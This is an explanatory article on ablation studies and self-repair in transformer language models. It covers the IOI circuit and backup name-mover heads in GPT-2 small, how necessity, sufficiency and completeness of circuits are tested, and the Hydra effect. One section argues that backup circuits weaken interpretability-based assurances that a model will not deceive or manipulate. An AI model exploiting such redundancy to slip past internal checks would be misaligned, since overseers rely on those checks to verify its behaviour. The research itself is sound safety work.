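# Self-repair and backup circuits: what ablating a circuit can show about a model's behavior

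## Ablation, circuits and the discovery of backup heads

A language model takes in text and computes a score for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain these outputs by working out what each part of the network does and how its results reach other parts. Its main experimental tool is ablation, in which researchers replace one part's output with something uninformative and check whether the behavior they are studying survives. If the behavior fails, the part mattered, at least under that replacement. Survival is weaker evidence that the part doesn't matter, because later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can preserve a behavior even when the parts that normally produce it are ablated.

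### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream for each token position. The stream begins as an encoding of the token, and every later component reads from it and adds its result back in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expresses the state of the stream after any layer as the sum of the initial encoding and everything the attention modules and MLP layers have added so far.

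The sum lets researchers separate the contributions of single components. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that it also lets any component influence any later one, even one many layers away. So if something written in layer 9 is removed, every component from layer 10 onward receives a different input and may produce a different output.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then writes a weighted mixture of transformed information from them. A layer contains several heads working in parallel. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, passes each through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the vector's original size. MLPs mainly transform information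 already at a position, though they often also supply stored facts.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector. In GPT-2, the OpenAI model family used in most of the work described here, this step subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the vector's overall size, and applies a learned linear map. A final matrix then turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the model's probabilities, and raising one token's logit by one point relative to another's multiplies the odds of the first token over the second by about 2.7. Because the normalization divides by the vector's size, the effect of each component's contribution depends on how large everything else in the stream is. Removing one component can therefore change the scale of all the others.

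### Circuits and three ways to ablate them

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behavior. To run a circuit on its own, they ablate everything outside it and see what the remaining components output. Researchers usually specify the behavior with a set of prompts that exercise it, so a circuit is always a circuit for some task on some family of inputs.

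Ablation replaces a component's output during a run without changing the model's weights. Everything downstream then computes on the altered residual stream. Researchers have to choose what to put in place of the original output, and three options are common.

Zero ablation, the simplest method, sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues distrust it, with good reason, because zero is an arbitrary value. Suppose a head writes roughly the same vector on every input, with small variations that carry the information. Later components may rely on the constant part, so zeroing the head can damage the model in ways unrelated to that information. Wang and colleagues also found zero ablation noisy in practice.

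Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and deletes whatever varies, so the set has to be chosen carefully. For instance, if every sentence in the set repeated a name, the average would preserve the information that some name occurs twice.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its actual output on another input. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), define it with a second input drawn independently of the first; other researchers choose the second prompt by hand so that it differs in exactly one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), recommend the hand-picked version, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal internal states. However, this version misses components that do the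 same thing on both prompts. For example, swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the components that register which leader is named, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country.

An ablation result therefore shows only whether a component mattered relative to what replaced it. Sometimes the choice of replacement doesn't affect the conclusions, though nobody can know this in advance. Li and Subramani zero-ablated circuits for six tasks in several models, repeated the work with mean ablation, and reached the same conclusions.

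### Mary, John and the name movers

The best-studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, a team at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, set out to explain how GPT-2 small does this. The model is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The team chose IOI because it involves real language but can be solved in three steps: find the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

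The prompts came from 15 templates filled in with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name (such as "Mary") minus its score for the wrong one (such as "John"). Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

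They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over a matching set of prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These prompts have the same grammar but no repeated name and no single right answer. They averaged within each template, so the ablated head's output still carried the usual grammatical information for its position and lost only the information relevant to the task.

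The researchers searched backward from the model's output. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output with the output it gives on the three-name prompt, but only along the routes that reach the logits without passing through another head. The resulting change in logit difference measures the head's direct effect on the answer. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect.

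Three of the heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero), push the model toward the right answer. At the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word, they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". They also copy what they attend to. When the team simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team therefore called them "name mover heads".

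Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to a name, but they lower its score instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the model's predictions to reduce the training penalty for confident mistakes. The intact model's answer therefore depends on the balance between heads that raise the score of "Mary" and heads that lower it.

Copying names is not enough to solve the task, because "John" is also in the sentence. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John), attend to the second "John" and write a signal that the name movers use when computing where to attend. This signal reduces their attention to "John". It encodes both the name and the position to avoid, and the position has the greater effect. Replacing the outputs of these four heads shifted the name movers' attention back toward "John".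 The remaining heads in the circuit mostly detect that "John" is repeated.

### The knockout that barely hurt

In the account so far, steering heads point the name movers at "Mary", and the name movers write her name into the output. But every type of head the team had found came in several copies, which suggested they might have missed some. To check, they ablated all three name movers in the same run.

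If those three heads were the route by which the name reached the output, the logit difference should have collapsed. It fell by 5%.

They then repeated the original search inside the damaged model. Near the output, heads that had contributed only slightly before the knockout were now the main contributors. The team picked the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class and named them backup name mover heads. They acknowledge that the cutoff, a direct effect above 2%, was arbitrary, and report that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. The eight heads added because of this experiment make up almost a third of the 26 in the published circuit. Even with them included, the circuit failed the hardest of the team's own tests for missing parts.

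The negative name movers also changed. After the knockout, they reduced the model's preference for the right answer by less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to increase it. So the model kept its answer partly because some heads contributed more to it and partly because others counteracted it less.

Wang and colleagues found that the eight backup heads did different things in the intact model. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resembled ordinary name movers. Two (10.2 and 11.9) attended to both names about equally and copied both, which should do little for the *difference* between the names. Head 11.2 attended more to "John" and copied him, which favored the wrong name. The last one, 9.7, attended to the second "John"; the team describe it in the main text as apparently copying the subjects of clauses, and in an appendix as writing negatively. They say they did not thoroughly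 investigate the differences among these heads. The label "backup" describes what the heads do after the knockout and is a poor guide to what they do in the intact model.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later replicated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the same three name movers from GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of about 11%, which is larger than the original 5% but still small. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each group separately and adding the effects. If the two groups worked independently, the effects would add up to the combined damage. An excess of this size is what you would expect if each group had been compensating for the other's removal.

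Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of such a pair, A and B, as an OR gate. The output is right if either one works, so breaking only one changes nothing. A researcher who ablates components one at a time, as most searches do at first, could conclude that neither matters. Real heads don't behave exactly like logic gates, and the name movers did show up in the search, but ablation made them look less important than they were.

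Wang and colleagues guessed that models have backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely too heavily on any of them. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout. A footnote in the IOI paper gives what may be a better explanation. Training is unlikely to preserve two perfectly redundant parts, but parts that look redundant on one narrow set of sentences may well do different work on other text.

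The team also left open whether the effect existed outside their one example. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of a hand-built task, and again found self-repair. The repair was incomplete and varied a great deal from prompt to prompt.

### What rides on it for safety

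The methods used to study how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence about Mary matter mainly because people would like to apply them to behaviors such as deception. Testing a model's outputs can show that it is able to do something, but never that it is unable to, so Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most require looking inside the model. They also warn that finding a mechanism and confirming its causal role does not guarantee control over the behavior, and they give self-repair as one reason.

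The most ambitious version of the hope is called enumerative safety. Its earliest clear statement is probably in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and proposed that a complete list of the model's features (the internal representations of particular concepts) would be a large step toward it, since one could then make statements about all of them. They note that a model that represents the world has to represent its unsavory parts, so the statement needed is closer to "no deception feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z" than to "no deception feature exists". Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, restated the aim and called the idea vague and highly speculative. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features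 in Language Models* (2023), used the name and described the goal as a guarantee against dangerous behavior. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates it as exciting if possible and likely out of reach of current techniques. Backup heads make the goal harder to reach, because a complete list of a model's parts does not show what each part does once others fail. A statement about which features take part in circuit X is only as reliable as the map of circuit X, and that map has to include whatever takes over when X breaks.

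Most practical work focuses more narrowly on a single behavior and a single circuit. It tends to conclude either that *the behavior depends only on this circuit*, which denies that the model has any other route to the same output, or that *removing this circuit removes the behavior*, which predicts the result of an intervention. If researchers had not ablated the three name movers together in the IOI work, they would still have had sound evidence about the intact model from attention patterns, copying scores and direct effects. They could have made either claim about those three heads based on that evidence, and both would have been false.

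## Stating the claim: necessary, sufficient or complete

A sentence like "the behavior depends only on this circuit" can mean several different things, and an experiment that supports one reading may have no bearing on another. A researcher who has identified a circuit C could be making any of four claims about it:

- C carries the behavior in the intact model. On an ordinary run, with nothing ablated, the answer comes from C.
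- C is necessary. If someone ablates C, the behavior fails.
- C is sufficient. If someone ablates everything outside C, the behavior survives.
- C is complete. It contains every route by which the model could produce the behavior, including any that matter only after others have failed.

We can picture a route as a chain of components from the prompt to the answer. A necessary circuit includes at least one link of every chain, so ablating it breaks them all. A sufficient circuit includes every link of at least one chain, and a complete circuit includes every link of every chain.

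"Removing this circuit removes the behavior" is a claim that the circuit is necessary. "The behavior depends only on this circuit" is a much stronger claim, because it requires the circuit to be complete, with no other route to the behavior. Evidence about which components produce the behavior in the intact model doesn't establish either claim, as the name mover example showed.

### Inputs, ablation, metric and threshold

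Whether a circuit is necessary, sufficient or complete depends on the set of inputs, the kind of ablation, the metric and the threshold.

Wang and colleagues' published account of their circuit in GPT-2 small covers sentences built from their original templates, and a claim of necessity or sufficiency based on it has the same scope. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the middle of their prompts, so that both names occurred twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John instead did no harm. With the extra sentence about Mary, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the published account doesn't cover.

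The choice of replacement can reverse a result even on the same sentences. Some heads in the circuit detect that "John" is repeated and pass on where he first appeared. The team replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences where the position information was different, and the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they did this to the S-inhibition heads. When they instead used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the fall was less than 8% as large. Someone who ran only the second experiment might have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

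A metric can make a component look more or less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is a worse measure of a component's contribution because it changes only when the right answer overtakes a wrong one. If ten components contribute equally and the answer needs nine of them, the gain in accuracy may appear to come from whichever one happened to put the right answer ahead. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can mislead in a run where the model strongly favors the wrong answer, because almost any damage then lowers that answer's score and looks like an improvement.

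Finally, calling a circuit sufficient requires choosing how much of the model's performance it must recover. The IOI circuit, run alone, reaches 87% of the intact model's logit difference, so it would pass an 85% threshold but not a 90% one. The circuit's size also matters, because the whole model is trivially necessary, sufficient and complete. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by 1% of the components recovering 80% of the performance than by 10% recovering 90%.

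A full statement of a necessity claim would read something like, "On sentences from these 15 templates, replacing C's outputs with their averages over three-name prompts lowers the mean logit difference by at least 80%." The wording is clumsy, but readers can tell what result would refute the claim.

### Two routes and a truth table

Wang and colleagues use a simple example to show why sufficiency isn't enough. Suppose a model contains two separate, identical circuits, A1 and A2, and gives the right answer if either works. The table shows the result of each combination of ablations for this model and for one that needs both circuits.

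| A1 | A2 | Answer if the model computes "A1 or A2" | Answer if it computes "A1 and A2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | right | right |
| works | ablated | right | wrong |
| ablated | works | right | wrong |
| ablated | ablated | wrong | wrong |

The row where only A1 works shows whether A1 is sufficient, and the row where only A1 is missing shows whether it is necessary. In the "or" model the answer is right in both rows, so A1 is sufficient but not necessary, and the same is true of A2. In the "and" model the answer is wrong in both rows, so each part is necessary and neither is sufficient. In both models, only the pair is complete.

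A missing part is easier to notice in the "and" model than in the "or" model. A researcher who has found only A1 in the "and" model will run it alone, see it fail, and keep looking. In the "or" model, A1 passes that test perfectly. To detect the missing part, Wang and colleagues use a completeness test, which ablates the same parts in the circuit and in the whole model and compares the results. With A1 ablated, the one-part circuit has nothing left, while the whole model still answers correctly through A2.

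They saw something similar when they compared their real circuit with a smaller one that left out all the backup name movers and both negative name movers. Run alone, the smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the intact model's logit difference of 3.56, closer than the published circuit, which came within 0.46. Judged by sufficiency alone, the circuit doesn't need the backup name movers.

The table also shows that ablating A1 and running A2 alone are the same experiment. In general, C is necessary exactly when the rest of the model is *not* sufficient, provided the ablation and the threshold stay the same. A failed test of necessity therefore shows that the rest of the model is sufficient. The three name movers failed this test, which means that the rest of GPT-2 small could do 95% of the job without them.

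### Noising and denoising

The "or" and "and" cases need different experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two, each using a pair of similar prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt, with the answer "Rome") and "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted prompt, with the answer "Paris").

Noising tests whether some components' outputs are necessary to maintain the behavior. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, overwrites those outputs with the ones from the corrupted prompt, and checks whether the model still answers "Rome". This is resample ablation with a hand-picked second prompt. Denoising tests whether some components' clean outputs are sufficient to restore the behavior. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, pastes in those clean outputs, and checks whether the model answers "Rome" again.

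Noising starts in the top row of the truth table and denoising starts in the bottom row. If the researcher changes one part at a time, both methods end up in the middle rows, but noising compares the result with the top row and denoising compares it with the bottom row. In the "or" model, the model answers correctly in the middle rows, just as it does in the top row, so noising finds neither A1 nor A2, while denoising finds both. In the "and" model, the middle rows give wrong answers, so noising finds both parts and denoising finds neither.

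The "and" case, where the model needs two activations together, is easy to overlook. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for people outside the field, describes pasting an activation from an Eiffel Tower prompt into a run on a Colosseum prompt. If the output doesn't move toward "Paris", *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. But the pasted activation may have contained that information and had no effect because the model also needed a second activation, which still came from the Colosseum prompt.

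Showing that a component is sufficient to restore a behavior is also weaker than showing that it can produce the behavior alone. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but its clean output already contains the results of everything upstream, so this doesn't show that the neuron could do the task by itself.

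Denoising is the right tool for a plain "or", where A2 does the same thing whether or not A1 works, but it is poorly suited to backup heads. A backup head contributes little on a clean run because the name movers are working, so pasting its clean output into the corrupted run should restore little. Denoising can reveal what the name movers do, but to see what the backups *could* do, a researcher has to ablate the name movers first or activate the backups artificially. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends something like the second approach. Besides ablating active components, researchers would inject high activations into inactive ones, and count a component as a cause if either intervention changes the behavior.

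### Which inferences hold

A small ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant, although people often infer that it does. The name movers are one counterexample, and McGrath and colleagues give a toy model that shows why. A component x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is whatever a later component adds. In the self-repairing version, f is 0 when x = u and becomes u when we set x to zero, so the output is u with or without x. In the erasing version, f is always −x, which cancels x, so the output is 0 with or without x. Ablating x changes the output in neither version, even though x supplies the whole output of the intact self-repairing model and contributes nothing to the output of the erasing one.

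Real self-repair is less thorough. McGrath and colleagues found that in the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Heimersheim and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring, since the remaining 30% of a large contribution is usually still visible. But researchers tend to rank components by effect and keep those above a cutoff, and a component that shows only 30% of its true effect can easily fall below that cutoff. McGrath and colleagues also say that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, small measured effects are least reliable for the most important components.

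A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, as the "or" model shows, and it can also be necessary without being sufficient. Chang and Bergen (2025) explain in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a circuit is sufficient but not necessary if it duplicates work done elsewhere, and necessary but not sufficient if it performs one indispensable step of a longer computation. Their own example is meant to be both necessary and sufficient. They looked for the smallest set of weights in a language model that could predict the next token from the current token alone, with nearly all the other weights set to zero. In Pythia 1B, a billion-parameter model, 0.17% of the weights (not counting those that convert between tokens and vectors) were enough to match such predictions closely, with a correlation of 0.96. Ablating subnetworks of this kind made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text.

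They needed the ablation because a circuit can be sufficient without the intact model using it. A search that is free to keep or discard millions of weights can partly create the subnetwork it finds. Their search also found subnetworks that imitated these predictions, though less well, in untrained models with random weights.

A large effect from ablating a circuit doesn't show that the circuit is the only route to the behavior. Most ablations leave some of the behavior intact, and whatever remains came from outside the circuit. Even when nothing remains, two routes may have shared the ablated component, or the model may have a second route that it uses only on inputs nobody tested.

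However, a large effect does support necessity. If the researcher ablates C and the behavior vanishes, then C was necessary on those inputs, under that ablation and by that metric. Self-repair by definition reduces the damage from an ablation, so it can explain why ablating an important component has only a small effect, but not why a behavior disappeared. A critic could still object on other grounds, for example that the replacement values broke parts of the model unrelated to C, or that the inputs were too narrow.

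Discovering a dormant backup also raises the question of whether the researchers' account of the intact model was wrong. Philosophers have debated similar cases for decades, usually using examples that involve assassins and rocks.

### Assassins, rocks and backup heads

The simplest definition of a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and ablation is one way to apply it. David Lewis developed the best-known philosophical theory of this kind in 1973, and he recognized at once that the test can miss causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him. B, who would otherwise have fired, sees A pull the trigger and holds back. The dictator would have died even without A, so A fails the but-for test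 despite having killed him. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an effect and, in doing so, stops another from producing it.

Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. If assassin A kills the dictator while B waits as a backup, A still caused the death, even though the dictator would have died without A. Similarly, finding a dormant backup refutes the claim that a circuit is complete, and also the claim that it is necessary if the backup is strong enough, but it doesn't refute the account of what carried the behavior in the intact model. The IOI backups already contributed a little before the knockout, so an account that mentioned only the three name movers would have been slightly incomplete even for the intact model.

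The comparison doesn't fit all eight backups, either. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so no name mover's output can reach them. Ablating the name movers therefore can't change what these two heads write, only how the later MLPs and the final normalization transform it.

In overdetermination, unlike preemption, two causes act at once and either would have been enough. If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, neither passes the but-for test. Mueller explains that this could happen in a network if either of two neurons can drive a third close to its maximum, so that once one is active, the other adds almost nothing. Ablating either one alone would then have little effect, and a search over single components would miss both. One neuron might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, with the third predicting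 the names of countries. The two would look redundant on a narrow set of prompts but distinct on a wider one. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push toward the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so ablating each one has a visible effect.

Mueller argues that such cases matter even though effects in a network come in degrees, because researchers turn those degrees into a yes or no when they choose a cutoff for which components belong in the circuit. Mueller also rejects the idea that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others, which would make the omissions systematic.

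Lewis's method for showing that A was the real cause was to look for a chain of dependences. The bullet in flight depends on A, and the death depends on the bullet, because B has already held back by the time it is in flight. Researchers who trace a circuit backward link by link use a similar method, which has the same problem. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. Yet the hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Likewise, showing that one head affects a second and that the second affects the answer doesn't show that the first affects the answer.

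In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) offers another method. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. In Halpern's equations, Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's rock hits if he throws *and* Suzy's doesn't hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. Halpern applies the but-for test to Suzy's throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. Without her throw, the bottle doesn't shatter, so her throw was a cause. No choice of variables to hold at their actual values makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does.

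McGrath and colleagues suggest that this framework could help decide which components deserve credit for an output. In a transformer, a researcher can apply it by ablating the name movers while holding the backup heads at the outputs they gave in the intact run. Measuring a direct effect goes further and holds every other component fixed. That is too restrictive for some purposes. The S-inhibition heads, for example, work entirely by changing what the name movers do, so freezing the name movers hides the S-inhibition heads' contribution. Halpern's definition allows the researcher to freeze only the backup heads.

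Halpern's definition also treats events that were both needed differently from events that were each enough. If a forest fire needed both lightning and a dropped match, each was a cause of the fire. If either would have been enough, the two together were the cause and each was only part of it. That result can change if the causal model includes more detail about how the fire started, and Halpern says there is no convincing way to argue that any one definition of causation is right. Whether a head in a circuit counts as a cause may therefore depend on whether the researcher describes the network in terms of heads, layers or neurons.

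### Twenty edges or sixteen thousand

Necessary and sufficient sets can also differ greatly in size. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models tell living agents from inanimate causes. A person, such as "engineer", is more likely to follow "The bridge was inspected by the", while a thing, such as "storm", is more likely to follow "The bridge was flooded by the". They measured the model's preference as the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. They kept only the prompt pairs, about half of the total, on which the model preferred the right kind of noun for both prompts.

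They then ranked the edges (the connections between components) in four models by an estimate of how much each mattered. To test sufficiency, they used denoising: they ran the model on the "flooded" type of prompt and pasted in the top-ranked edges from the "inspected" type, adding edges until the preference had recovered by at least 85%. To test necessity, they used noising, which is the reverse: they corrupted top-ranked edges in an uncorrupted run. The table gives both results on a scale where 1 is the intact preference and 0 is the preference on the corrupted prompt.

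| Model | Edges in the sufficient circuit | Preference left after corrupting the top 20 edges | Preference left after corrupting the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

Ablating 20 edges is enough to destroy the behavior, but reproducing it takes between 67 and 840 times as many. The last column shows that other groups of 20 important edges don't have this effect. Punzo and colleagues tried consecutive groups of 20 from further down the ranking and 100 random selections from the same range, and none came close to destroying the behavior.

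Removing one connection is enough to break a path through the model, but restoring the path requires all of its connections. If every path passes through the same few connections near the input, a very small set will be necessary while the smallest sufficient set is very large. This seems to be roughly what happened. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer ranked among the most important, and the two types of verb were already distinguishable there, but most of the direct contribution to the final preference came from later MLPs and little from that layer.

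Part of the result may also be close to trivial. If a researcher replaces the first layers' input from the verb "inspected" with the input they would have received from "flooded", the model is in effect processing a different sentence, and its answer should change. Showing that the answer depends on the verb reveals little about how the model represents animacy. A headline such as "20 connections control animacy in a language model" would be true as a claim of necessity, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it to mean that those 20 connections perform the computation.

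Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit by deleting the whole sufficient circuit and repeating their search on what was left. The best circuit they found recovered less than 0.05% of the preference. When they deleted only the top 20 edges, the best circuit recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%. This is good evidence against a compact backup for these sentences, although they acknowledge that their search could have missed a more widely distributed one. And if the 20 edges carry the verb into the rest of the model, deleting them would also have removed the input to any backup.

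The circuits were sufficient only for a fairly narrow task. When the team changed both the sentences and the target words, using prefixes from an existing linguistic test set and names in place of common nouns, the full models still chose correctly 84% to 94% of the time. The circuits did so 52% of the time in Qwen, 47% in Gemma, 17% in Llama and 5% in GPT-2 small.

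## Measuring how much later components make up for an ablation

Researchers usually measure self-repair as the difference between how much a component adds to the answer's score in the intact model and how far the score falls when that component is ablated. They use this to tell an unimportant component from one that later components compensated for.

### Direct, total and compensatory effects

Researchers run the intact model and record each component's direct effect on the answer's score. They then ablate one component, let the later components recompute their outputs, and record the change in score. If the score falls by less than the ablated component's original direct effect, they compare the later components' direct effects in the two runs to see which ones changed.

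Direct effects are easy to calculate because the residual stream is a sum. After dividing it by its overall size, *s*, the model computes the answer's logit by multiplying each entry of the result by the matching entry of a fixed vector *w*, which belongs to the answer token, and adding up the products (written as a dot below). If *s* keeps its value from the intact run, each component's share of the logit is a separate term:

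direct effect of *c* = (output of *c* · *w*) ÷ *s*

The total effect compares two complete runs:

total effect of ablating *c* = (answer's logit with *c* ablated) − (answer's logit in the intact model)

Before applying either formula, McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary from the answer's logit. Otherwise, a uniform shift in all the logits, which doesn't change the model's probabilities, could look like damage or repair.

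If nothing after *c* responded to the ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as *c*'s direct effect changed. If the replacement output is unrelated to the answer, *c*'s new direct effect is close to zero, so the logit would fall by about *c*'s original direct effect. Any difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in *c*'s direct effect must come from later components or from the final normalization.

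McGrath and colleagues add up what the later layers do. Their compensatory effect is a sum over every attention and MLP layer that comes after the ablated one:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect in the ablated run − direct effect in the intact run)

Rushing and Nanda get a similar quantity for single heads by subtraction:

self-repair = (change in the answer's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

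In one example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the part of the expected 0.5 drop that did not occur. This subtraction counts everything that reduced the drop, including the final normalization, while the sum over layers counts only what later layers contributed.

Self-repair can also be negative. If a head was lowering the answer's score, removing it should raise the score, and self-repair is negative when later components pull the score back down. But if the head was raising the score, negative self-repair means the score fell by more than the head had been adding. Rushing and Nanda call this second case downstream breakage, because later components depended on the head's output and worked less well without it.

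### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind came across self-repair while trying to automate ablation studies. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. One prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

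They resample-ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time at the last position, using 15 alternative prompts from the dataset and averaging the results. The results varied widely from one replacement prompt to another, but on average the ablated layer's direct effect fell to about zero, as it should under an ablation.

The team expected each layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, they found that the total effect was smaller. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so ranking layers by direct effect would give quite a different order from ranking them by total effect.

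The direct effects in the ablated runs showed why. When the team ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than in the intact model, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though they noted that the real effect is less dramatic. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the top token's score, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

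To see how general this was, they ablated every layer on every prompt. For each layer, they plotted the compensatory effect against the layer's original direct effect and fitted a straight line. The line's slope measures how much of the loss compensation makes up, while the variance explained measures how predictably compensation follows the size of the loss. The study's best-known number, 92% at layer 23 of 32, is variance explained, not the share of the lost score that later layers restored. The slope was below 1 at every layer past the 13th, and the share restored in the middle layers was the 70% mentioned earlier.

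The 92% is also a poor illustration of the Hydra effect, although the team attributes it to that effect. When the team ablated early layers, later attention layers accounted for much more of the response than MLPs did. The MLPs' share grew as the team ablated deeper layers. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that had been lowering the score and now lowered it less. So at the layer where compensation was most predictable, later attention layers did little to replace the attention that the team had removed.

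Direct and compensatory effects were only weakly related near the start and end of the network. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage, but early layers have almost no direct effect, so later layers had little direct contribution to replace. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer removes a lot at once, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of the text a language model processes. Rushing and Nanda wondered whether ablating one head at a time would give cleaner results. They ran most of their experiments on a million tokens of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and also tested GPT-2 models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with one from unrelated text.

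For many heads in Pythia-1B, ablation had a smaller effect than the head's direct effect predicted. This was true even of heads in the last layer, which are followed only by the final normalization because Pythia models run the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel.

A head typically matters on only a small share of tokens, so averaging over all tokens would mostly measure noise. The researchers therefore measured self-repair for each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. On these tokens, many later-layer heads showed self-repair in every model family, but the amount differed from head to head, and no simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads, fits the data.

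Ablating single heads was no cleaner than ablating layers, and the results for individual tokens were messier still. Across 5,000 tokens in Pythia-410M, heads 20.6 and 22.11 both looked repaired on average, but some tokens showed almost no repair. On others, the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head. Another head, 20.14, had large direct effects with no clear relationship to the change in the logit, possibly because later components made up for its loss almost completely.

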